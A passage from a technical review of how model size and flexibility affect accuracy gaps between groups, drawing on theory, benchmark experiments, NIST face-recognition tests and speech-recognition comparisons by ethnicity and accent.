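Subramonian and colleagues also vary the ridge penalty, with three-quarters as many inputs as examples. They treat a strong penalty as equivalent to a short training time. This is an approximation, and the error from stopping early is at most 1.69 times the error from the matching penalty. With a strong penalty, *k* is close to 1 at every model size. As the penalty weakens, *k* rises above 1 in overparameterized models and falls below 1 in underparameterized ones, then levels off. When *m* is close to *n*, *k* first falls and then rises.

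An intermediate penalty or stopping time therefore minimizes amplification near *m* = *n*. In a clearly overparameterized model, the strongest penalty brings *k* closest to 1, but the model then learns almost nothing about either group. Subramonian and colleagues sensibly recommend weighing amplification against overall error. Their prediction for large models differs from what Bell and Sagun saw in ResNet-18, where *k* peaked early in training and then fell.

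A separate analysis considers data in which half the inputs vary in both groups and the other half vary only in the minority. The minority's error peaks at model sizes that depend on the ratio of inputs to examples, and there can be more peaks when a smaller share of the inputs vary in both groups. In some settings with fewer inputs than examples, the minority's error levels off above the majority's no matter how large the model gets.

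Examples from the majority provide no information about the effect of an input that never varies among them. Suppose 1,000 inputs vary only in the minority, and the training data contain 9,500 people from the majority and 500 from the minority. The model then has to estimate the weights for those 1,000 inputs from the 500 people in the minority. Data from more people in the minority could fix this problem, but adding parameters can't.

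### Which assumptions matter

| | Maity and colleagues | Subramonian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distribution | Same in both groups | Can differ |
| Noise in outcomes | Same in both groups | Can differ |
| Hidden layer | Random, nonlinear | Random, linear |
| Penalty | None | Ridge, often close to zero |
| Range of sizes behind the main claim | More parameters than examples | Both sides of that threshold |
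| Main result | Minority error | Gap, relative to separate training |

The last row resolves most of the apparent contradiction. In the 60° example, the minority's error falls while the gap grows, so both papers' main conclusions would be true of the same model. Maity and colleagues' paper is more relevant to readers concerned with how many mistakes the model makes on the minority, and Subramonian and colleagues' to those concerned with inequality between groups. The analysis of features that vary only in the minority covers both each group's error and the gap.

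The hidden layer accounts for some of the remaining difference. A nonlinear layer acts as a built-in penalty, which makes the model more stable when data are scarce. Subramonian and colleagues' model has a linear layer, which lacks this penalty, so it stays unstable when it has about as many inputs as examples, however large *m* becomes.

Maity and colleagues call identical feature distributions the worst case for the minority, because if the distributions differed, a flexible model could tell the groups apart and apply a different rule to each. In Subramonian and colleagues' setting, the features do differ between groups, but the model is linear in the inputs, so it can't apply a different rule to each group. Instead, the difference in variances tilts the joint model towards one group.

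So neither analysis tests the main reason to expect complexity to help, which is that a flexible model can learn a curved rule or recognize when a different rule applies. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) notes that models with a fixed random first layer are "fundamentally limited" because they learn no features. Subramonian and colleagues cite a proof that random-feature models often can't learn even a single standard neuron, and they accept that amplification may work differently in nonlinear networks.

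### Networks that learn their own features

Theory for trained networks is less complete, and most of it concerns the order in which they learn things. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that trains both layers by gradient descent on small batches of data. The true signal is a quadratic function of the inputs, while the spurious feature is linear and therefore easier to learn. The paper proves that the network learns the true signal more slowly when the spurious feature is easier, and gives the rates. In its experiments, the network kept the spurious feature even after learning the true signal, with different neurons representing each. Training until the network learns the true signal would then not be enough to stop it from using the spurious feature. The theory also predicts that balancing the groups slows how quickly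 the network initially learns the spurious feature.

Bachoc and colleagues prove results for a much broader class of models, but their predictions are less exact. When a minority contributes little to the total loss, every solution that takes everyone into account lies close to one that ignores the minority. Gradient descent can get near the solution that ignores the minority and slow down there, because what remains to be learned barely affects the loss. Bachoc and colleagues derive a lower bound on the extra training needed to move from there to the solution that takes everyone into account.

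Their experiments suggest that size shortens this delay. They kept only 50 images of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 5,000 of each of the other nine. ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, needed 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach 90% overall. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, larger networks of the same family, needed 157% and 145% more. These are accuracies on the training images, so they measure how soon a network fits the rare class. A network could memorize those 50 images and still fail on new ones.

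Longer training also can't help the minority unless the model has enough capacity to treat the groups differently. One of Bachoc and colleagues' illustrations has a single parameter, whose best value is 0 for the majority and *c* for the minority. If the minority has a hundredth of the majority's weight, training to completion moves the parameter only about 1% of the way to *c*. There still seems to be no theory that predicts both groups' test errors as a feature-learning network grows.

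### The strongest theoretical case for capacity

One result on calibration is more encouraging. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities are right on average, so that 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance turn out to be positive. It is multicalibrated if this also holds, approximately, within each of many groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary training objectives can produce a multicalibrated model without anyone listing the groups.

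Their groups are all those that a network with *k* nodes can pick out from a person's features and predicted probability. Let *c* be such a network's output, between −1 and 1, *y* the true outcome and *f* the prediction. Multicalibration requires the average of

*c* × (*y* − *f*)

to be close to zero for every choice of *c*. If *c* is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this average is the group's typical prediction error multiplied by its share of the population.

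To prove this, suppose a 100-node network can identify a group that makes up 10% of the population, and the larger model's predictions for this group are 5 percentage points too low on average. The average above is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Raising the group's predictions slightly would lower the squared loss by at least 0.005², or 0.000025. A network with 102 more nodes could make that correction, using 100 nodes to recognize the group and two to keep predictions between 0 and 1. So if the best network of some size has this flaw, the best network with 102 more nodes must have a loss at least 0.000025 lower. Because the loss can't fall below zero, only a limited number of sizes can have the flaw.

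In general, if *α* is the smallest improvement that counts as noticeable, there are at most (*k* + 2)/*α* exceptional sizes. At every other size, a network with the lowest possible loss has violations no larger than the square root of *α*. The theorem holds even if the network can't express the true probabilities, so it is much stronger than the familiar observation that a perfect model is calibrated for everyone.

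The guarantee may require enormous networks, though. In the example, the bound allows about 4 million exceptional sizes, which could include every size below about 4 million nodes. Błasiok and colleagues show that adding a small penalty for each node to the loss avoids the exceptions. They also prove that for a related class of models, which depend on a limited number of inputs, the number of exceptional sizes can be about as large as the bound.

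A large enough network with the lowest possible loss leaves no sizeable misfit that a much smaller network could find and correct in any group the smaller network can recognize. But the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups, since the same violation allows ten times the average error in a group a tenth the size.

Calibration also doesn't equalize error rates. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are positive. In group A, the model gives half the members a 90% chance of being positive and the rest 10%. In group B, it gives half 60% and the rest 40%. If all these probabilities are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups. But if it predicts "yes" whenever the chance is above 50%, it misclassifies 10% of A and 40% of B. If the features contain no more information about B, that gap comes from noise, and calibration only ensures that the predicted probabilities match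 the actual frequencies.

Groups that the features don't reveal get no protection. In the earlier example with a single feature *x*, when *x* is between 0 and 0.5, members of A are positive and members of B are negative. If A is 90% of the population, a group-blind network with the lowest possible loss gives everyone in that range a 90% chance of being positive. That is correct on average across the two groups, but the true chance for members of B is zero.

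Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as "fairness comes for free". The theorem assumes unlimited data and computing power, and does not establish whether gradient descent finds a network with nearly the lowest loss. They suggest it may apply approximately when training uses each example only once, as is common for large language models, because each step then reduces the loss on fresh data. They knew of no experiments that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

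## Experiments that vary model size and flexibility

The theory above covers only simplified models, so evidence about how size affects real classifiers has to come from experiments. Researchers train models of different sizes on the same data and compare the errors by group. The results are easy to misread because a larger model can lower worst-group error without narrowing the gap, and because many of the best-known experiments use artificial groups, such as birds pictured outside their usual habitat, instead of demographic ones.

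### Boosted trees on census, law school and crime records

A boosted-tree model adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Deeper trees and more trees both make the model more flexible. With a depth of 1, each tree splits the data once, on one feature, so the sum can't represent effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a year of schooling raising pay more in one occupation than in another. A tree of depth 4 can combine up to four features.

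Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, varied tree depth from 1 to 8 and the number of trees from 1 to 500. They used the Adult census records, the bar exam results of 20,454 law students, and crime records from 1,994 American communities. The models did not receive race, sex or age as inputs. In each comparison, the researchers fixed the number of training examples at the size of the smallest group, then varied one group's share from 0 to 100%.

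On Adult, the mix of groups in the training data hardly affected either group's results, except when one group made up all or nearly all of it. Flexibility mattered more, and the gaps between men and women in AUC, true positive rate and true negative rate generally shrank as the trees became deeper and more numerous, whatever the mix. Results by race and age were similar. Overall AUC also tended to rise, though it fell moderately in models with 200 or more trees of depth 5 or more. Most of the narrowing of the gaps had happened before that point.

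This pattern suggests misfit. If women's incomes depend more on combinations of features than men's do, a model that can't represent combinations will predict women's incomes less accurately, and adding more women to the training data won't help much. Variance probably contributes too, since Chen and colleagues narrowed the false negative gap on the same records by adding training examples.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because Borza and colleagues show the gaps in shaded charts without numbers. They also chart only the differences between groups, so the evidence that the worse-served group improved is indirect. Overall AUC can rise even if neither group's own AUC does, because it compares people across groups as well as within them.

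The gap did not narrow significantly in two comparisons. One used the crime data by race, where the "groups" are communities with different racial make-ups. The data cover fewer than 2,000 communities, so extra flexibility may have added about as much error from variance as it removed from misfit. The other used the law school data, apparently by gender, although the chart's caption says race. Added flexibility did not appear to widen the gap in any comparison.

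The paper explains the gaps by a difference in how hard the groups are to learn, and offers a theorem in support. Each group has its own cutoff on a single feature, and its labels have noise with standard deviation *σ*. With *n* examples from each group, the expected gap is

√(2/π) × (*σ*₀/√*n*₀ − *σ*₁/√*n*₁)

A group with twice the noise would therefore need four times as many examples to close the gap. But the formula includes only the error in locating the cutoff, not the noise itself, which more examples cannot remove. The theorem also has no term for flexibility, so the only evidence for more complex models comes from the experiments.

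In a separate experiment with 48,612 intensive-care patients, the effect of over-sampling a group depended on how the training records were chosen. When Borza and colleagues drew 2,000 records at random from all the hospitals, raising a group's share improved its AUC or left it about the same. They then tried to reach the same shares by choosing which hospitals to draw from. In the comparisons by ethnicity and gender, raising one group's share above its share of the test data lowered AUC for everyone, including the over-sampled group. Hospitals differ in much more than demographics, so a training set drawn from a few of them can match the target mix and still resemble the test patients less closely.

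### Who gains from a better default model

A more accurate model can leave many members of a group worse off. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on American mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning. They distinguish two ways the newer methods could affect racial groups differently. A flexible model can find relationships that a simple one misses, or it can "triangulate" a characteristic that lenders exclude, such as race, by inferring it from the other variables.

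Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. In their model of the credit market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups, mostly because of its flexibility.

A borrower gains here if their predicted risk falls, which is a different matter from whether the prediction is accurate. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default in each of two groups, and that a simple model gives everyone a risk of 10%. A flexible model separates them further, and all its predictions are correct on average:

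| | Lower-risk borrowers | Higher-risk borrowers | Squared error, simple model | Squared error, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80%, with a risk of 5% | 20%, with a risk of 30% | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Group B | 40%, with a risk of 5% | 60%, with a risk of 13.3% | 0.090 | 0.088 |

Predictions improve for both groups, but 80% of A's borrowers now look safer, compared with 40% of B's, and most of B would pay a higher rate. Both models predict the right average for each group, so if some borrowers in a group look safer, others must look riskier.

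Blattner and Nelson measured how well a model ranks borrowers within each group, and found that a flexible model raised AUC by about the same amount for minority and non-minority applicants. Fuster and colleagues measured who benefits from the new predictions, so their result is compatible with this finding and is weak evidence about error gaps in either direction.

### Larger networks that did worse on rare groups

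*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that increasing model size can hurt. It uses two image datasets in which the label usually correlates with an irrelevant feature. In CelebA, the network has to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

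Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and gender, or of label and background. When blond men are the worst group, worst-group error is the share of them that the network labels as not blond. This is the false negative rate for men, and it is a poor estimate of their overall error rate because few of the men in CelebA are blond.

Ordinary training gave high worst-group error at every model size. Sagawa and colleagues therefore reweighted the examples so that each group counted equally, and trained models of different sizes on the reweighted data.

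| Data | Range of sizes | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-10, width 1 to 96 | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 1 to 10,000 random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | Varying numbers of random features | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error fell as the models grew, so anyone choosing by average error alone would have picked a large model. The large models also classified every training image correctly, including those of blond men. They had evidently memorized these images without learning a pattern that let them classify other blond men correctly.

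The simulated training set has 3,000 examples, each with a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature depends on the true label but is noisy, so the best rule that uses it alone misclassifies about 16% of examples. The spurious feature has almost no noise, but it indicates an attribute that matches the label in only 90% of examples.

A rule based on the spurious feature therefore has about 300 exceptions in the training data, and a rule based on the core feature has about 480. A large model can fit either set exactly by using accidental details of each example, but each exception fitted this way requires extra weight on those details. Training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so it favours the spurious rule, which has fewer exceptions to memorize.

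A small model can't memorize the training examples, so it gets some of them wrong. Under reweighting, the two minority groups make up half of the total weight, and the spurious rule misclassifies nearly all of both groups. Its weighted error is about 50%, compared with 16% for the core rule, so training favours the core rule.

By the same rough count, model size should stop being a problem when the groups are equally large, because the spurious rule then has 1,500 exceptions and the core rule still has about 480. Sagawa and colleagues found that with equal groups, large models had lower worst-group error than any small one. Larger models also did better when the spurious feature was replaced with noise. For a simplified linear model, they proved that worst-group error is at least two-thirds with enough extra parameters and can be below a quarter without them. However, the proof requires the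 majority to outnumber the minority by at least 2,000 to 1.

Reweighting fails in large models because it works by giving some errors more weight, and a model that fits every training example has no training errors left to weight. In the linear analysis, weighted and unweighted training learn the same decision rule. A stronger penalty on large parameters did reduce the worst-group error of large networks, but it raised their average error.

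Sagawa and colleagues got better results by discarding data than by reweighting it. They cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the images with reweighting had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Larger networks had lower worst-group and average error on the reduced data, but higher worst-group error on the full, reweighted data.

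### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Reweighting requires group labels for the training data, which many developers do not have. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of model size when training without these labels. They varied the depth and width of several families of image networks and of the language model BERT. Some of the networks were pretrained on other data, and others started from random parameters. Within each series of sizes, they kept the training settings fixed and trained each network until it fitted nearly all of its training data.

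The image tasks were Waterbirds, detecting blond hair in CelebA, and detecting lipstick in CelebA, where earrings are a misleading clue. The text task was MultiNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading clue in MultiNLI because they occur mostly in contradictions.

Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Among pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily as size increased on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it was about 18% lower with a 152-layer ResNet than with an 18-layer one. Size made little difference on the two CelebA tasks, or for any network that started from random parameters.

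The errors were high to begin with, so keeping them from getting worse is a modest result. Pham and colleagues report worst-group errors under ordinary training of 61% on Waterbirds, 42% on blond-hair classification and 33% on MultiNLI. Earlier work had reached 15%, 12% and 22% with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the highest loss of any group.

The training objective explains much of the apparent conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' results. Under ordinary training, mislabeling every blond man adds less than one percentage point to a network's average error, so training does little to make even a small network learn what distinguishes them. Reweighting gives small networks a much lower worst-group error, but large networks lose this improvement. Without reweighting, small networks have little of this improvement to lose as their size increases.

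Pretraining probably explains why size sometimes helped. Sagawa and colleagues also used a pretrained network on Waterbirds, but they kept it fixed and added random combinations of its outputs, which increase a model's capacity to memorize without adding information about the bird. A pretrained ResNet-152 has better features as well as more parameters. If these features identify birds more reliably, a rule based on the bird leaves fewer exceptions, and the model is more likely to learn it. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their design can't separate the effect of size from that of better pretraining.

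The memorization mechanism also requires a rare group and a strong misleading clue, so it doesn't explain error gaps in balanced data without such a clue. In Bell and Sagun's experiments, which used data of this kind, widening ResNet-18 almost eliminated difficulty amplification.

### Seven datasets, mostly with demographic groups

More recent evidence on demographic groups comes from *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026), which compares ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers under ordinary training. The researchers tuned their baseline models on each dataset. The table gives accuracy, or AUC for the two skin disease datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

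| Task (groups) | Worst group, ResNet-18 | Worst group, ResNet-101 | Gap, ResNet-18 | Gap, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair (gender) | 83.8 | 83.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| UTKFace: gender (race) | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FairFace: race (gender) | 66.3 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Facet: visible face (gender) | 64.3 | 63.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| HAM10000: skin cancer (age) | 84.7 | 85.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
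| Fitzpatrick17k: skin cancer (skin tone) | 88.4 | 88.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Waterbirds: bird type | 84.2 | 88.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Tan, Hu and Zhang conclude that a larger model is not a reliable way to improve fairness. They are right about the gap, which narrowed on two datasets and widened on five. Every change was smaller than the standard deviation across runs of ResNet-18.

The results for the worst-served group are somewhat better. Its score rose on four datasets, and by more than that standard deviation on three of them (UTKFace, FairFace and Waterbirds). It fell on three others, but never by more than the standard deviation. As in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, the larger networks never clearly hurt the worst-served group and sometimes helped it. On FairFace, its error fell from about 34% to 32%, but the other group's error fell by nearly as much.

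Waterbirds looks different here because its groups are defined by background alone. A network that relies on the background does well on waterbirds and badly on landbirds when the background is water, and the reverse when it is land, so most of the difference in accuracy between the groups averages out. Within each type of bird, accuracy differed between backgrounds by an average of 33 points with ResNet-18 and 19 points with ResNet-101, so the larger network relied less on the background. On the six demographic datasets, the same measure changed by at most 1.5 points.

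The contrast is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from artificial groups. Tan, Hu and Zhang also found that many bias-reduction methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but that these gains were harder to achieve with demographic groups. They suggest that background clues may be easier to overcome than the subtler differences between people.

The experiment covers a narrow range of model sizes. ResNet-101 has only about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18, and even ResNet-18 has far more parameters than any of these datasets has images. The results therefore can't show what happens when a flexible model replaces one that is too simple for the task, the case in which Borza and colleagues saw gaps shrink.

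Other training choices often mattered more than size. On Facet, the gap ranged from 4.2 to 6.8 points across four optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training), compared with 4.3 to 5.6 across the four network sizes. Starting from pretrained parameters improved overall accuracy, especially on small datasets, and tended to help the worst-served group, but it did not consistently narrow the gap.

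On Fitzpatrick17k, a larger network made no difference, but training on randomly altered copies of the images (rotated or shifted, for instance) raised the worst-group score from 88.4 to 90.2. Giving each group its own classifier raised the worst-group score slightly on two datasets and lowered it on the other five.

### Removing capacity from a trained network

Engineers often prune a trained network, deleting the parameters that seem to matter least, to run it on cheaper hardware. Pruning can therefore show which people's predictions depend on the removed capacity. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks that recognize blond hair in CelebA. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but errors became much more common on a small subset of images. Pruning disproportionately reduced accuracy on images with features that were rare in the training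 data.

*Pruning Has a Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2022) traces such losses of accuracy to two properties that can differ between groups. One is the gradient of each group's loss, which measures how quickly that loss changes when the parameters change. Training ends when the gradient of the average loss is close to zero, but the groups' own gradients can still be large if they cancel out. If group A supplies 90% of the data and group B 10%, B's gradient must be nine times as large as A's and point the opposite way for the two to cancel. A small change in the parameters that lowers A's loss will then raise B's by nine times as much.

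The other property is how close a group's members lie to the boundary between the two predictions. Predictions near the boundary flip first. This probably matters more in networks that fit all their training data, where both groups' gradients are close to zero.

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that pruning could remove more than 90% of a network's weights without reducing its accuracy or substantially increasing its bias. With further pruning, the networks' predictions became less certain and bias increased.

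These experiments suggest that large networks have a lot of spare capacity, and that accuracy falls first on rare or difficult cases when pruning removes more than that. They don't show that adding capacity would help the people affected by pruning. A pruned network also differs from a small network trained from scratch, because it keeps much of what the large one learned.

### Results by study

| Study | Groups | Change in capacity | Worst-group error | Gap |
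|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borza and colleagues | Demographic | Deeper and more numerous boosted trees | Probably fell | Mostly narrowed, with two exceptions |
| Fuster and colleagues | Demographic | Traditional models to machine learning | Not the outcome studied | Differences in interest rates grew |
| Blattner and Nelson | Demographic | Logistic regression to XGBoost, with more features | Ranking improved | Almost unchanged |
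| Sagawa and colleagues, reweighted data | Hair colour by gender; birds by background | Wider networks, more random features | Rose | Widened |
| Sagawa and colleagues, equal groups | Same | Same | Fell | Not the outcome studied |
| Pham and colleagues, pretrained | Mostly artificial | Deeper and wider networks | Fell on two tasks, flat on two | Not the outcome studied |
| Pham and colleagues, from scratch | Mostly artificial | Deeper and wider networks | Flat | Not the outcome studied |
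| Tan, Hu and Zhang | Six demographic datasets, one artificial | ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 | Fell clearly on three datasets, flat on four | No clear change |
| Hooker and colleagues | Rare features in face photographs | Pruning | Rose | Widened |

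## Error gaps in large vision, speech and language models

Researchers can enlarge a network and keep everything else the same, but companies seldom do this when they replace one large system with the next. They usually give the new version more parameters, but they also train it on more data, from different sources and with a revised method. Any of these changes could explain a narrower error gap.

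More data alone can shrink a gap, as the learning curves in the section on sample size showed. If a developer adds data and also makes the model ten times larger, people may attribute the smaller gap to the model's size even if the extra data caused it.

Models that one developer releases in several sizes give better evidence, but they often differ in more than size. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) compares versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, across languages. Larger versions made fewer errors, but nearly all the languages kept the same rank, from easiest to hardest, at every size. Two of the versions have the same number of parameters but received different amounts of training.

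### Household objects from different regions

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 image classifiers on photographs of household objects. The photographs came from Dollar Street, the collection Bell and Sagun used to compare income groups, and GeoDE, which has 61,000 images from six regions. They measured the gap in accuracy between Europe, where the classifiers did best, and Africa, where they did worst.

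On Dollar Street, the average accuracy gap between Europe and the worst-performing region was 14.5 points for ResNets and 17.0 points for the best version of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, respectively. As models improved on Dollar Street, accuracy rose for both regions but almost twice as fast for Europe, so the gap grew even though the worst region's error rate fell. The ratio between the two error rates must have grown too, because Europe's started lower and fell by more points.

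Richards and colleagues also write that the gap between regions on Dollar Street more than tripled from the least accurate models to today's best. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that recognizes few objects in any region can't have a large gap between them.

Neither more parameters nor more training images narrowed the gap when each was examined separately. On average both seemed to widen it, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. Changes in training method affected the gap about as much as moving to a new generation of models. Five variants of ResNet-50 that differed in training or design had gaps between 13.5 and 16.2 points on Dollar Street. This 2.7-point spread is slightly larger than the 2.5-point difference between the average ResNet and the best CLIP.

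Image quality is consistent across regions in both collections, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain the gap. Both collections also contain roughly equal numbers of images from each region. A shortage of suitable training images is a more plausible explanation, and the researchers tested it by retraining only the last layer of a vision transformer on Dollar Street photographs, which hardly changed the network's capacity. The last two columns below are estimates that assume the best and worst regions lie equally far from the average.

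| Test | Average error | Gap | Worst-region error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, before | 76.5% | 17.1 points | 85% | 1.25 |
| Dollar Street, after | 23.2% | 5.5 points | 26% | 1.27 |
| GeoDE, before | 34.6% | 4.9 points | 37% | 1.15 |
| GeoDE, after | 23.0% | 1.6 points | 24% | 1.07 |

On Dollar Street, the difference between the two regions' error rates fell by two-thirds, but their ratio barely changed because retraining reduced errors by about 70% in both. This is a large gain for the worst-served region, but it doesn't show that the region gained more than others. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how Dollar Street labels its objects. The GeoDE result is better evidence that representative data helps, since the gap narrowed by both measures on photographs from a collection that wasn't used in retraining.

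DINOv2, which has only 86 million parameters and was trained on curated data, had the smallest GeoDE gap of the 98 models, at 2.5 points. Its gap on Dollar Street was still large.

### Face recognition by sex, age and region

Face recognition has become much more accurate, but the largest gaps between demographic groups have not reliably closed. In 2019, NIST reported that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. *SensitiveLoss* (2020) cites NIST tests in which 165 of 167 algorithms misidentified Black women more than twice as often as white men, and some did so about 40 times as often.

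A more accurate face recognition algorithm does not necessarily have a smaller gap in false matches between groups, although NIST expected the most accurate algorithms to have smaller differences because they made far fewer errors. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, 0.003% in its main comparison. At that rate, a better algorithm misses fewer matches, but the gap in false matches narrows only if it distinguishes faces more evenly across groups.

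Face recognition error rates can still differ greatly between groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's face recognition tests, reports results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics. For men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of East Europeans, while the rate in the other regions highlighted was between 1 in 1,550 and 1 in 3,700. The range is much wider when women and other ages are included. NIST puts the same algorithm's rate at about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is about 220 times as high, although the difference is only 1.4 percentage points.

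These examples may not be typical. In NIST's December 2025 summary, one algorithm's estimated false match rate for West African women was about 4 times its rate for East European women, while another's was about 60 times. NIST also notes that some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. So a buyer can choose an algorithm with a much smaller gap, and the choice of developer may matter more than how recent the algorithm is.

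Searching a large database multiplies even a small error rate. NIST gives the example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and that women never match men. A search for a woman who isn't in the database will return a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man. One remedy is to set the threshold to suit the group with the most false matches, but this causes more missed matches for everyone.

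Training data explain part of the gap. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* notes that algorithms from Asian developers showed no dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and white faces in the 2019 tests, unlike those from American developers. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) reports a similar earlier finding that a combination of Western algorithms recognized white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, while a combination of East Asian algorithms did the reverse. If the group that is harder to recognize depends on who developed the algorithm, the faces themselves can't be the only source of the difficulty.

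But the training data can't be the only cause either. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes a study in which women, Black people and younger people were harder to recognize for every matcher tested, including some that don't learn from data. The same paper cites an experiment suggesting that darker skin tone is not the main cause of lower accuracy for African Americans.

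Photography affects missed matches more than false matches. According to NIST, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height can photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent.

Ageing can also reverse which sex is harder to recognize. Grother reports that men are generally easier to recognize than women, except in their teens. When one 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched for people ten years after they were first photographed in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. Teenage faces change quickly, so this gap probably reflects how much information the old photograph still holds.

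None of these results isolates capacity. NIST tests algorithms as black boxes, without examining how large they are or what they learned from.

### Speech recognition by ethnicity and accent

Speech recognition offers better evidence about size. Errors are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from three generations. The oldest, Wav2Vec2, turns sound into letters without any model of language. Whisper learns from its training transcripts which words tend to occur together. The newest systems, such as Qwen3-ASR and Granite, pass the sound to a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

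The study tested whether these language models, which learn mostly from standard written English, would widen the gaps. It first used about 26,000 recordings of American speakers reading the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results.

| Model | Parameters | Error, Black speakers | Error, White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 0.3 billion | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
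| Whisper-small | 0.2 billion | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 0.8 billion | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 points | 1.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 billion | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Granite | 2 billion | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 points | 1.3 |
| Granite | 8 billion | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |

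Black speakers had the highest error of seven ethnic groups with every model, so their column also gives the worst-group error. Their error rate fell from 41.6% with Wav2Vec2 to 8.5% with the larger Qwen3-ASR. The gap between Black and White speakers shrank by nearly two-thirds in percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates almost doubled because White speakers' error fell by a larger proportion.

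Within each family, the larger model made fewer errors on Black speakers. The gap with White speakers narrowed by both measures in Whisper and Qwen3-ASR but widened by both in Granite.

With Whisper-large-v3, the gap between Black and White speakers nearly disappears, but comparing only those two groups misses a larger disparity. White speakers had the second-highest error rate of the seven groups. Asian speakers had the lowest, at 3.3%, less than a third of the rate for Black speakers.

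The choice of groups also affects Ginjala and colleagues' main conclusion, that pretrained language models do not widen racial gaps. They use the ratio of the worst-served group's error to the best-served group's. The larger Granite model has the lowest ratio of the competitive models, at 2.3, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper. But between Black and White speakers, both Qwen3-ASR models have a higher ratio than any version of Whisper. The larger Qwen3-ASR model still has the lowest error for Black speakers of all nine models, which probably matters more to the people using it than the ratio does.

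The accent results come from a second collection, Common Voice, with about 16,400 recordings from volunteers. The table compares the accents with the highest and lowest error out of the six.

| Model | Highest error | Lowest error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 25.2% (Indian) | 11.8% (Canadian) | 13.4 points | 2.1 |
| Whisper-small | 20.3% (African) | 6.3% (Canadian) | 14.0 points | 3.2 |
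| Whisper-medium | 13.2% (Indian) | 4.2% (Canadian) | 9.0 points | 3.2 |
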